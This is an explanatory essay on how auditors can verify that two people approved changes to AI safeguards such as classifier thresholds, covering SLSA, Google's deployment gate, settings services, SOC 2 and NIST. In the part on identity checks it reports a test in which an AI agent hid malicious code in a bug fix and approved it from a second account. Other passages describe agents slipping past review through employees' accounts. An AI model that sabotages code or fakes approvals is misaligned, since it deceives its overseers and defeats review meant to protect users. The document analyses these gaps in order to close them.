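Both kinds of evidence are only as trustworthy as the platform. The specification says a summary offers no protection if a malicious insider controls the verifier, and SLSA doesn't address malicious producers. If Ana's company runs its own forge and signs its own summaries, its Level 4 status is still the company's own claim.

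Contributors disagreed about whether SLSA should require this evidence. In October 2025, Hennen (2025), a Google engineer, drafted a change titled *Remove provenance requirement* because other requirements seemed to cover most of it. Another contributor objected that existing guides already tell organisations to require code review, and that attestations add a way to check on the platform. A third pointed out that platforms' own records of rule checks must eventually expire. Hennen had meant the draft as an exploration and closed it three days before the release.

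The objections were sound. An investigator can search GitHub's rule check results for only a month, but provenance the company keeps with the repository would still be there a year later.

### When a control lapses

An auditor examining a year of changes needs to know whether the review rule was on throughout. SLSA calls this continuity. The organisation has to establish continuity for each control from a specific starting commit, and makes no claims about earlier commits. If a commit lands while the control is off, continuity has to start again from a later commit.

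For example, Ana's company turns on two-party review on 3 March. On 9 June an administrator turns it off for ten minutes, and Ana merges a threshold of 0.95 without review. That commit can't qualify for Level 4. The next day Dev merges a new greeting with Ben's approval, and his commit can qualify for Level 4 again, even though it still contains Ana's unreviewed threshold.

A Level 4 summary for the newest commit therefore doesn't prove that two people agreed to everything in it. The auditor needs the summary for the commit that introduced the threshold, or the date continuity began. The summary doesn't include that date, although SLSA lists the length of continuity as a possible addition.

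A commit's provenance can include the time each control started. SLSA's own software for GitHub, source-tool, carries that time forward from one commit's provenance to the next. An auditor who expects a control to have started on 3 March but finds a date in June knows the control lapsed, even if GitHub's audit log has expired.

### How a summary expresses Level 4

Version 1.2 is inconsistent about how to write Level 4 in a summary. The Source chapter defines the level, but its list of permitted values stops at `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3`. The chapter on the summary format gives `SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_4` as an example of a valid value.

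The shorter list is probably an oversight, because nothing else in the specification suggests that platforms can't report Level 4. Still, a program that follows the list literally might reject a valid summary, and a platform might report Level 3 for a change that two people had agreed to.

SLSA also defines a separate label, `SLSA_SOURCE_TWO_PARTY_REVIEWED`. A platform may add it to a summary at any level, provided the change meets the same review requirements. An auditor who cares mainly about approval could ask for this label as well as the level, which would avoid any dispute about the list.

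### When an AI agent writes the change

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent can't be one. The requirement counts the uploader, who isn't necessarily the author. If an agent drafts a change to the threshold, the result depends on who uploads it and who approves it:

| Uploader | Approver | Do two trusted persons agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, after checking the agent's work | Ben | Yes |
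| The agent, from its own account | Ben | No, only Ben |
| The agent, from its own account | Ana, who gave it the task | No, only Ana |
| The agent, from its own account | Ben and Carla | Yes |
| The agent, through Ana's account | Ben | Only if Ana has agreed to the change |
| Ana | An AI reviewer | No, only Ana |

When the agent works through Ana's account, the forge's record looks the same as if she had uploaded the change herself. The record lists two trusted persons, the uploader and the reviewer. But the specification requires both to agree to the change, and Ana can't agree to something she hasn't seen. A company that lets agents use employees' accounts should require two human reviewers, because its records can't show which changes the employees read.

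Requiring one approval isn't enough when agents open pull requests from their own accounts. The forge records the agent as the author and a human as the approver, so the requirement is met with only one human involved. If that person also instructed the agent, they have changed the safeguard without anyone else reviewing it.

TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, an open-source project in which an AI system writes code from a request, runs checks on it and produces a signed record of the process. A set number of people from a larger group must approve the result, and their approvals are recorded as evidence. A threshold of two would match the number of people Level 4 requires, but the company would still have to show that both were entitled to approve.

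### The exception for trusted robots

An organisation may permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-party review. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories, and Dependabot, which updates a project's software packages. The exemption requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Possible evidence of this, according to the specification, is that the robot's program comes from Level 4 source and a hardened build system.

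An AI coding agent is a poor fit for this exception because one person can tell it what to write, even if nobody can alter its program alone. A company could still argue that its agent qualifies, since the definition covers only identity and code. An auditor shouldn't accept that argument for an agent that takes instructions from Ana, because she could then change the threshold without anyone else's agreement.

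Simpler bots can cause the same problem. If a bot copies thresholds from a control panel into the repository, two people may have reviewed the bot's code while only one chose the thresholds. The summary has no standard field showing whether a commit relied on the exception. An auditor should ask for a list of trusted robots and the files each may change.

### Why SLSA dropped two-party review and brought it back

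The 2021 version of SLSA required two trusted persons at its highest level. According to *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain* (2024), version 1.0, released in April 2023, covered only the build process and deferred the other tracks. Three contributors explained on the SLSA blog in 2025 that when work on the Source track resumed, the community initially left out two-party review because it couldn't agree on whether to include it.

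The main objection was the burden on small projects. Large companies often make review mandatory early on, but a project with one maintainer has nobody else to review changes. The three contributors proposed the requirement again because SLSA's revised threat analysis had shown it to be the strongest control against many kinds of malicious source changes.

To meet the objection, they required two-party review only at the highest level, so a single maintainer can still reach Level 3. They also suggested that reviews cover "security relevant properties", so that reviewers wouldn't feel obliged to discuss trivial matters such as variable names.

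The burden on small projects is a weak argument against requiring two-party review at a company that runs a widely used AI service, because the company has other employees and its prompts and thresholds are a small part of its code. The company might reasonably worry about emergencies, such as a classifier that fails at night when only one engineer is available. Level 4 has no emergency exception for people, so if the engineer merges a fix alone, that commit doesn't qualify for Level 4 and the company has to restart continuity.

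The narrower scope of review is more of a problem for AI configuration. A reviewer could conclude that raising the threshold to 0.80 creates no security hole without asking how many harmful outputs score between 0.50 and 0.80. The scope the specification recommends is only a minimum, and for safeguard changes companies should also ask reviewers to assess the effect on users.

### Which tools can issue Level 4 evidence

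Any platform that meets the requirements can issue Level 4 evidence, but in 2026 few seem to do so. GitHub and GitLab can enforce rules on protected branches, and the specification names gittuf as another way to do this, but none of the three appears to issue SLSA source summaries itself. In *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA*, Smith (2025) wrote that Level 4 had become the "gold standard for production code" at the software company SAS, but he didn't name the tool that produces the evidence.

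The best-documented option is source-tool, which works with GitHub. In March 2026, its project page, SLSA's *source tool*, described it as a proof of concept still in development. Developers were updating it as of July, according to Ecosyste.ms.

Whenever someone pushes to a protected branch, source-tool creates provenance and a summary and stores them in the repository as Git notes. The tool's requirements document from SLSA, written for a June 2025 draft of the standard, explains how it decides on Level 4. It checks that GitHub's settings:

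- require a pull request with at least one approval
- dismiss stale approvals after new commits
- require review from code owners
- require approval of the most recent push.

source-tool doesn't check who approved Ana's change. Its provenance includes the account that pushed, the commits before and after, the controls in place and timestamps, but the document doesn't list the reviewer among them. This is better than a screenshot of the settings page, because the tool records the settings at each push. But it still infers the review from the settings. One of SLSA's own guiding principles advises against such inferences because configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

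An approval can be missing even when all the settings are correct, as in GitHub's merge queue failure. The settings also allow one human to approve an agent's pull request.

Bypasses are another weakness. The document recommends reserving GitHub's bypass list for removing content that the company can't legally keep, but acknowledges that nothing technically prevents other uses. An auditor who receives a Level 4 summary from source-tool still has to look for bypasses and retrieve Ben's review from GitHub.

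## Google's check for review before production

SLSA's evidence covers a change only until it merges, not what the servers load afterwards. A deployment gate covers this last step by blocking anything that lacks the required evidence from running in production.

Google (2019) described its gate, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), as a check that someone has properly reviewed and authorised production software and configuration. Borg, the system that runs programs on Google's server clusters, launches more than 4 billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, according to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025). Google built BAB so that no employee, and no attacker using an employee's account, could change production alone. SLSA began in 2021 as a public version of BAB, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper. Other companies run similar gates, including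 Block, which links its gate to the change-management rules it must follow as a listed financial company.

### What the gate requires

Google keeps most of its source code in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve a change before it is submitted (merged). The owners of the affected system must also approve. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, a locked-down build system then builds the program from the source and signs a record of what went into it.

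Each service on Borg runs under its own identity, which it uses to prove to other services that it may read their data. The service's owners write a policy that sets out what code and configuration may run under that identity. Changing the policy is itself a code change that needs review, so Ana could not quietly relax it before deploying her threshold. By default, the policy has three requirements:

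- Google can trace the program back to human-readable source, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The program comes from submitted source in a specified part of the repository.
- Any configuration supplied at deployment, including values typed on the command line, has gone through the same review and submission as code.

The third requirement matters most for AI configuration and is less common elsewhere. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in a Google book, observes that engineers who would never build a production program from a modified local copy may still deploy a configuration change without saving it to version control or asking for review.

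Services without access to sensitive data can have a looser policy or turn BAB off. Because the criterion is access to data rather than potential harm to users, a classifier that reads private conversations would probably fall under the strict rules, but a service that only serves system prompts might not. Google also lists iterative development of machine learning code among the few cases that don't suit human review before deployment, and says it uses other controls there. An auditor would have to ask whether tuning a classifier's threshold counts as iterative development.

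### Ana's threshold at the gate

Suppose Ana's company has a gate like Google's and supplies the threshold to the classifier service at startup. At 10:38 an operator asks to restart the service with the new configuration. On Borg, this request would go to the central controller, Borg Prime, which consults BAB before issuing the certificate the service needs to prove its identity. The operator's permission to deploy is not enough. The gate finds that the program comes from submitted source and that the configuration containing 0.80 is in the main branch, so the service starts and is live at 10:40.

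If the operator had typed 0.90 on the command line, the gate would have rejected it because nobody had submitted that value. It would also have rejected an unmerged 0.95 from Ana's laptop.

Rollbacks are harder to judge. Suppose the safety team later lowers the threshold to 0.60 and an operator restarts the service with the previous configuration. Ben approved 0.80 at the time, so the old file still meets Google's three default requirements, although nobody has approved going back to it. Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring each version to be recent enough. For configuration, that rule would also hinder a legitimate rollback after a bad release, so a company might prefer to require a new approval to restore an older threshold.

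BAB keeps an audit trail of the code and configuration that each job used. To be useful to an investigator, an entry for Ana's change would need roughly these contents:

```
time       10:38
identity   harm-classifier
policy     version 12, enforcing
program    7a41f0...  built from commit 88d3e2...
config     commit d20c9f...
result     all rules met
action     ALLOWED
```

This information may be spread across several logs. Google's engineers had to join three logs to recheck Borg jobs after deployment, because a request to run a job contained only references to the packages and reserved machine resources it would use.

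| What must be shown | Support from the "allowed" entry | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | Indirect, through the rule that submission requires review | The repository's enforcement of that rule, and the link between accounts and people |
| Entitled reviewer | Indirect, through the rule that owners approve | The list of owners on that day |
| Same content | The exact configuration that the gate checked | The merge, which must have produced what Ben approved |
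| Right order in time | Direct, because the gate decided before the service started | The gate's mode, and the absence of an override |
| Same content in production | Direct, for values supplied at the start | The service, which must not have loaded other values later |

The entry is most useful as evidence of what production ran, which is where the forge's records are weakest. It adds little about the reviewer. BAB checks that the content was submitted, and Google Cloud writes only that submission "generally implies" a code review. If an administrator had bypassed the review rule in the repository, the gate could still allow the change. It could also allow a faulty merge like those that GitHub's queue produced in April 2026, because the wrong threshold would be in the main branch. A company could reduce this risk by making the gate require the approval itself, or a SLSA summary of it.

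Google's gate originally looked up a file's origin by its hash. Many builds produce an empty file, so millions of records accumulated under that one hash, and the gate had to accept the file if any of those records met the policy. Short configuration files pose a similar problem. A file that contains little except the number 0.80 has the same hash wherever it appears, so a gate could accept an approval for internal testing when the file is deployed to the public service. Spradlin and colleagues recommend attaching the record of origin to the file itself.

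Google operates the repository, build system, Borg Prime and logs that supply all of this evidence. Google says that automated requirements and manual controls protect the components that enforce BAB, but doesn't list them. Spradlin and colleagues concede that code review doesn't protect against two insiders working together or an attacker who controls several accounts.

### When a job runs without passing

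In audit-only mode, a gate checks each deployment and logs the result but blocks nothing. *How to Ensure Software Provenance. Just like Google* (Long, 2021) lists this as one of three modes that Google had described. Google's current account describes two modes. Deploy-time enforcement blocks jobs that don't meet the policy, although services can opt out with a justification. Continuous validation checks jobs that are already running, at least once a day, and notifies the owners of any that don't meet the latest policy.

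Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began with monitoring alone and found that its operations team was spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now usually enforce the policy from the start, after a brief trial to check the rules.

If Ana's change passes in audit-only mode, the result is as good as a pass under enforcement, provided the check ran before the service started. The modes differ when a change fails, because in audit-only mode it still goes live and someone has to notice the log entry. A job may also start because the check was not working. Spradlin and colleagues say that this "fail open" design is often necessary to keep a service available, especially when a company first introduces enforcement. The log should record the result of the check separately from the action taken, because an entry containing only "allowed" would not distinguish either case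 from a proper pass.

Engineers at Google can also override enforcement with an emergency flag, but they have to give a justification. BAB logs the justification with details of the job and a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Spradlin and colleagues add that a company must audit every override quickly and keep overrides rare, because a malicious override may be impossible to pick out if there are too many.

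### Reconciliation after release

Some tools compare deployed commits with approved pull requests only after a release. JFrog's *GitHub Integration for PR Merge Evidence* describes a tool that runs after a company successfully promotes a version of its application to a chosen stage, such as production. The tool looks for the merged pull request behind each commit added since the previous release. It attaches a signed record to the version and marks the commits it can't match as unresolved. Collecting this evidence does not block or delay the promotion.

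According to JFrog's *View GitHub PR Merge Evidence*, the record includes the commit ranges, who merged each pull request and when, and the names of the approvers. It also flags stale approvals. The listed contents include a merge time but no approval time.

Suppose again that Ben approved Ana's change only at 11:30, after it went live, and that a reconciliation tool ran at noon. The tool would find Ana's commit, a merged pull request and Ben's name. Its report would accurately describe the records at noon, but it would not show whether Ben had approved the change by 10:40.

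A gate that requires the approval can prove that the approval came first even if the company's clocks are wrong, because the service could not have started without it. Reconciliation has to compare the time of the approval with the time live use began. GitHub supplies the first, and if the deployment log supplies a reliable time for the second, reconciliation can prove prior approval too. JFrog's setup also includes a GitHub add-on that signs a record when a pull request merges. If that record already names Ben and its time is reliable, he approved the change before the release.

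Reconciliation is still useful alongside a gate. It can't cause an outage by blocking a good release, and it can cover releases that predate the gate and find changes that went live through an override. But it starts from deployed commits, so it misses values changed in a control panel.

### Settings that change without a deployment

BAB makes its decision when a job starts, but many services load prompts or thresholds from a live settings service while they run. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, while restoring the previous model began on Monday and took about 24 hours. Companies want this speed, and they get it by skipping the build and deployment steps where a gate would normally check for approval.

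Google has such routes as well. In an incident report quoted by Willison (2025), Google wrote that policy data with blank fields entered a live database on 12 June 2025, spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the software that read it, disrupting several of its cloud products. Google had released the software itself region by region. The incident shows how far a change can spread without a new release, though the quoted passage doesn't mention whether anyone had approved the data. BAB's rule covers configuration supplied during deployment. Spradlin and colleagues say companies often need a completely separate system to require a second person for later changes.

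The settings service therefore has to check for approval before it applies a value. LaunchDarkly, which sells such a service, stores prompts and model settings in what it long called AI Configs. In *Approvals updates for AI Configs*, Fosbrook (2025) announced that customers could require approval for changes to these configs. According to LaunchDarkly's *Configuring approvals for an environment*, a config keeps its old state until a reviewer approves the change and someone applies it. A company can require one to five approvals, but it can also let people approve their own requests or apply changes that a reviewer has declined. So a log entry marked "approved" proves little without a record of the approval settings in force at the time.

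According to LaunchDarkly's *Approval request settings*, creating, archiving or deleting a config does not trigger an approval request. Deleting a config that contains a protective instruction could remove the protection, so the company has to use its staff roles to restrict who may delete configs.

Other vendors handle later edits and delays differently. ConfigCat's *Approval Flow & Scheduled Changes* describes a service that cancels an approval if the owner edits the request, and blocks a request if someone has meanwhile changed the same setting. With Datadog's *Feature Flags Approvals*, a colleague can apply an approved change at any later time. An approval from March might therefore take effect in June, so an investigator needs both dates.

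The advantage of a settings service over a Git repository as evidence is that the same system records the approval and publishes the value. Its records may still not show which value the classifier used, because the classifier could be working from a stored copy, or from a default in its own code if it couldn't reach the service. Logging the version of the setting with each decision to block or allow an output would show this.

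### Emergency tightening and later approval

Suppose that at 02:00 users discover how to get harmful outputs that score just under the threshold of 0.80. Ana, who is on call, wants to lower the threshold to 0.50, but nobody on the safety team will be awake before 07:00. If 200 such outputs get through each hour, waiting for a reviewer would let through another 1,000. A rule that makes her wait protects the approval record but leaves the people the safeguard is for less safe.

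Acting alone also has risks, because a threshold of 0.50 blocks more legitimate answers and urgent protective work can break a service. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, was increasing how much data its firewall could inspect to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase, so engineers turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug that disrupted service for customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, until engineers reversed the change about 25 minutes later (Cloudflare, 2025). The engineers had followed the standard procedure, so a second signature might well not have prevented the outage.

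According to *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's report on the repairs, most configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic monitoring and rollback. Cloudflare also widened emergency access, which only a handful of people had before, and rehearsed it with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Wider access makes it more likely that someone can act at 02:00, but it also gives more people a way around the normal process, so prompt review of each use becomes more important.

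A company can avoid part of the conflict by approving an emergency setting in advance. Carla could approve 0.50 in the afternoon, and Ana could apply it at night if needed. Two people would then have agreed to the setting before it went live, although only Ana would have decided when to apply it. The company could also let one person lower the threshold but require two to raise it. This rule is easy to enforce for a number but not for a system prompt, because a program can't reliably tell whether new wording strengthens or weakens a protection.

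If neither option exists, an explicit override leaves better evidence than letting Ana approve her own request, because her self-approval could later look like an ordinary review. LaunchDarkly offers an override for its feature flags but not for AI Configs. A customer that requires a second person's approval for prompts would therefore need a reviewer on call.

Suppose Ana uses an override to change the threshold at 02:10 and opens a pull request with the same value. Carla approves it at 09:00, and the company deploys it through the gate at 09:30. The gate's record proves prior approval from 09:30 onwards. Between 02:10 and 09:30 the threshold ran on Ana's decision alone, but Carla's later approval does show that a qualified colleague examined the change within seven hours and chose to keep it.

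Google's account of BAB doesn't mention a deadline for reviewing an emergency change or a requirement that anyone approve it afterwards. The daily check does look for jobs deployed through an override, and it notifies the owners of any that don't meet the policy. A company that allows emergency changes to safeguards should set a deadline for approving them, restore the old value if nobody approves the new one in time, and label any approval given after the change as retroactive. Otherwise Carla's approval at 09:00 could later be mistaken for permission given before Ana made the change at 02:10.

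## What outside auditors accept as proof of approval

US drug regulation has distinguished authorship from approval in electronic records since 1997. Part 11 of Title 21 of the federal regulations sets out when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will trust an electronic record and its signatures as much as signed paper. The current text, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, and is short enough to apply clause by clause to Ana's threshold.

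### A signature that states its meaning

Under section 11.50, a signed record must clearly indicate the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must also appear in any version that people read, including a printout. With surnames and the date left out, the record of Ana's change would look roughly like this:

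```
record    threshold file at commit d20c9f...
change    0.50 to 0.80

signer    Ana     10:00     meaning: authorship
signer    Ben     10:05     meaning: approval
```

A Git commit labels Ana as author and committer but has no field for an approver. Review and approval are also separate acts under the rule. If Ben had only checked the change and Carla from the safety team had authorised it, the record would have "review" beside his name and "approval" beside hers.

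Section 11.70 requires signatures to be linked to their records so that nobody can cut out a signature, copy it or move it to another record "by ordinary means" to falsify that record. Ana must not be able to take Ben's approval of 0.80 and attach it to 0.95. A "Reviewed-by" line would be unlikely to pass, because anyone who writes a commit message can copy one. An approval signed with Ben's own key over a tree hash would pass easily, but Part 11 doesn't require cryptography here. A forge that ties Ben's click to one version, in a way that its users can't alter, could also meet the requirement. The words "by ordinary means" require only moderate protection, and someone who runs the forge's database might still be able to move an approval.

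The audit-trail clause, 11.10(e), requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped trails that independently record when people create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure earlier information, so the trail has to preserve both the old threshold of 0.50 and the new one. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA review and copy it. GitHub's audit log keeps most events for only 180 days, so the company would need to export them to meet the retention requirement.

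Part 11 also covers the second login that Ana uses for administrative work. Each signature must belong to only one person, and the company must verify that person's identity before issuing it. A signature that doesn't use biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user code and a password, and the company must ensure that using someone else's signature would take at least two people working together.

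Such identity checks have become more important now that AI agents can open accounts. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested models with internet access and their normal safeguards removed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the Anthropic report of the same name, one agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change. The project's records would have shown both an author and an approver, even though neither was a person.

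The rule doesn't itself require a second signer, so unless another rule forbids it, Ana could sign once as author and again as approver. It also applies only to records that FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency, which would not normally include a chatbot's threshold file. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant, but its measure on system prompts doesn't require a record of approval.

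### How a SOC 2 audit tests changes

Technology companies more often face a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is the relevant report for a year of threshold changes.

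The criterion for change management, CC8.1, expects a company to authorise, test and approve changes before putting them into use. It doesn't prescribe how. The company writes its own control, for example that someone other than the author must approve every change before release, and the auditor tests whether people followed it. The usual test has three steps:

1. Obtain the full list of changes released in the period.
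2. Choose a sample from the list, for example 25 changes.
3. Open the ticket or pull request for each one, and look for an approver other than the author and an approval date before the release date.

Ana's change passes. Ben isn't the author, and he approved at 10:05, 35 minutes before the threshold went live. The earlier variations on her morning show how much the third step can detect:

| Variation | What the auditor sees | Likely result |
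|---|---|---|
| Ben approves at 11:30, after the release | An approval with a late time | Fails, if the auditor compares times and not only dates |
| Ana approves from her second account | Two names | Passes, unless he matches accounts to employees |
| Ben works on billing | A colleague's approval | Passes, unless the control specifies who may approve |
| Ana changes 0.80 to 0.95 after Ben approves | An approval before release | Passes, unless he compares the two versions |
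| An operator sets 0.90 on the servers | A correct pull request | Passes |

The evidence in the first row can hide a late approval. Many tickets display only a date, so a change released at 10:40 and approved at 11:30 the same day looks fine.

An auditor can catch the middle three with evidence that a forge normally holds, so the weakness is in how companies word their controls. If the control is "A second person approves each change," the auditor tests only for a second name. With "A member of the safety team approves the final version of each threshold change," the auditor can check the approver against a team list and the approved version against a commit ID. Companies write their own controls, so they can choose vaguer wording that is easier to pass.

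### The list of changes

The first step of the test, listing the changes, deserves the most attention because auditors can only sample changes that are on the list. A list of merged pull requests is the easiest to export, but it tends to leave out the changes that nobody approved. If Ana pushes a threshold change directly to the main branch without a pull request, it won't be on that list, and an auditor won't find it even by inspecting every row.

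Auditors have to test whether a company's list of changes is complete as well as accurate, as the PCAOB's evidence standard requires of financial auditors. They can test accuracy by picking a change from the list and finding its pull request, but to test completeness they need to pick something that ran in production and look for it on the list.

Git makes part of the second test easy. An auditor can walk back along the main branch from the last commit of the year to the first and check that every commit appears on the list. As with gittuf's log, he can use an ID he saved at his last visit to check that the history hasn't been rewritten. Values that an operator sets in a control panel are not in Git, so for those he needs the settings service's history and a log of what the servers loaded.

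An incomplete list can hide gaps like the one Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages.

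An auditor who worked only from the log of flagged messages could have inspected every entry without learning that the platforms existed. Anthropic made a similar omission in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist than it had thought. Applying the flag to those platforms was a safeguard change, and it affected more conversations than most edits to a system prompt would, but The Next Web's account doesn't mention who applied it or whether a second person agreed.

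### What a sample of 25 can miss

Suppose the list is complete and contains 4,000 changes for the year, and the auditor picks 25 at random. If *K* of the *N* changes lacked approval, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is the number of samples without a bad change divided by the number of all possible samples:

```
P(miss) = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)
```

C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* items from *N*. When the sample is small compared with the list, the result is close to (1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ. If 1% of changes lacked approval, a sample of 25 gives 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78.

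| Changes without approval, out of 4,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 40 (1%) | 78% |
| 200 (5%) | 28% |
| 400 (10%) | 7% |

A clean sample is therefore good evidence only that the control does not fail often. Even if 450 changes lacked approval, more than one in nine, a sample of 25 would contain only approved changes about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 40 unapproved changes, the auditor would have to inspect about 290. If only one change in the whole year lacked approval, the auditor would have to inspect 3,800 to have the same chance of finding it.

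This is tolerable for many controls. Customers usually read a SOC 2 report to learn whether the company generally follows its own process, and one unapproved change to a billing page matters little. But one unapproved change to a safety threshold can weaken a protection for every user, so a low failure rate provides little assurance.

The sample may not include any changes to safeguards, such as thresholds. If 60 of the 4,000 changes affected safeguards, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 68% of the time. The audit report would then describe the company's change management accurately without covering any change to a safeguard. An auditor who cares about safeguards should ask for a separate list of those changes and can inspect all 60.

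A program can test the other 3,940. For each commit on the main branch, it retrieves the pull request, compares the author's account with the approver's, checks whether the merged content matches what was approved, and compares the approval time with the release time. A person examines only the exceptions. Reconciliation tools that match deployed commits with pull requests already do much of this. If the list is complete and the program's rules are right, the chance of missing a single unapproved change falls from 99.4% to nearly zero.

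Anthropic divided the work in the same way when it looked for misuse after finding the classifier gap. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful output. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Staff could not have read all 133 million exchanges, and a small random sample would probably have missed a handful of bad ones. Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept the original conversations.

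When a program tests all 4,000 changes, it applies any mistake in its rules to every one of them. If it counts Ana's administrative account as a second person, it will pass every change she approved for herself. It also can't determine whether Ben thought about what a threshold of 0.80 would let through. An auditor who inspects a few changes closely can ask him, so a small sample is still useful for judging the quality of reviews after a program has checked that they exist.

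### The blanks in NIST's controls

NIST's catalogue of security controls has a stricter rule than CC8.1 for companies that want one. Its dual authorization control, CM-5(4), applies the two-person rule to changes in selected components. The control's guidance, which myctrl.tools reproduces, also makes both people accountable for the change and suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

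To check whether reviewers rotate as advised, an auditor with a complete list of changes can count how often the same two people approve each other's changes. If Ben approved 58 of Ana's 60 threshold changes and she approved all of his, the auditor has a reason to read those reviews more closely, though Ben and Ana may be the only two engineers who understand the classifier.

NIST's CM-5(4) applies only to the components an organisation selects, and the organisation names them by filling in a blank in the control's text. A company that writes "model weights" in the blank meets the control in full, even if any engineer can change a classifier threshold alone.

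A related control, CM-3, requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them with explicit consideration of their effect on security and privacy, and document the decision. As csf.tools' *CM-3* shows, this control also has blanks, and the organisation decides which types of change it covers and how long to keep the records. A retention period of 30 days would comply with the text but leave an annual auditor with almost no records. An auditor therefore has to find out how the company filled in the blanks before testing either control.

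NIST groups its controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Open Security Architecture lists CM-5(1) in the high baseline. That control requires automated restrictions on who may make changes and automatic records of their enforcement. Open Security Architecture doesn't list dual authorization, CM-5(4), in that baseline, so an organisation can meet even the high baseline without it. A company's claim to follow NIST's catalogue doesn't show that two people must approve changes, unless the company says that it added CM-5(4) and where it applies.

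The NIST and SOC 2 requirements overlap. *CM-05 Access Restrictions For Change* links NIST's main control on who may make changes with two of the more detailed points under SOC 2's CC8.1. A company can therefore use the same logs and pull requests as evidence in both audits, but a gap in them will weaken its evidence for both.

### What Anthropic discloses about its own controls

In May 2025 Anthropic described its controls in unusual detail in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 is a set of stricter protections that the company introduced as a precaution against two dangers: people using a model to help make weapons of mass destruction, and outsiders stealing the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. Two of the measures resemble the controls that an auditor of threshold changes would look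 for:

| Measure | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | Access to model weights | A physical security key, a written reason and a second person's authorisation at the time of the request; access then expires |
| Change management | Code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure | Additional reviews on some changes, signed commits, and designated teams that own critical paths |

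The first measure is true two-person control. Its records should be good evidence because the second person has to agree before access begins. But the measure covers only access to the weights, not changes to a prompt or a threshold.

The second measure is closer to Ana's case, but it may not apply, because the report doesn't say whether "security infrastructure" includes the classifiers that block harmful output. The report lists those classifiers under "deployment measures" and describes how Anthropic builds, tests and updates them, but not who must approve an update. Updates can be frequent, since Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks of learning about a new way around them. Anthropic also exempts vetted customers from certain classifier actions, which removes a protection. The report describes how Anthropic checks these customers, but not whether two employees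 must agree to an exemption.

Anthropic may well apply the same reviews to its classifiers. The report was written to address misuse and theft, not an auditor's questions about approval. On its announcement page, Anthropic describes its more than 100 security controls as focused on protecting the weights. That priority is reasonable because a company can't take back stolen weights, whereas it can reverse a bad threshold in minutes once someone notices it. However, the flag on the human feedback platforms went unnoticed for eleven months.

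The wording of the review requirement also differs from what Anthropic had planned. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a non-binding outline from October 2024 that listed "mandatory code review on production code" as a way to remove standing access to the weights. The 2025 report mentions additional reviews "on some changes". The two statements are compatible if ordinary review was already mandatory, but an outsider can't tell whether it was. According to the report, signed commits are mandatory, which helps prove who wrote a change but not who approved it.

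Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had exceptions. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" and making figures on them more visible, but it gave no numbers. It also listed several certifications, including a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which means an auditor had tested some of its controls over a period of time. The public can't tell from this alone which systems the audit covered or whether the sample included a change to a safeguard.

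The missing details matter more as AI writes and reviews more code. In 2025 Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up re-review of small edits to pull requests that a reviewer had already approved. According to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into production. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) counts pull request reviews among the interventions that can block harm from its own models, so an auditor would want to know how many of those reviews a human carried out.

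The 2026 report also lists ten security controls for the weights, including two-party approval for access. The practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers can't know whether the two-party rule has an exception. Redacting the details is sensible, since they could help an attacker, but Anthropic could have said which controls had caveats.

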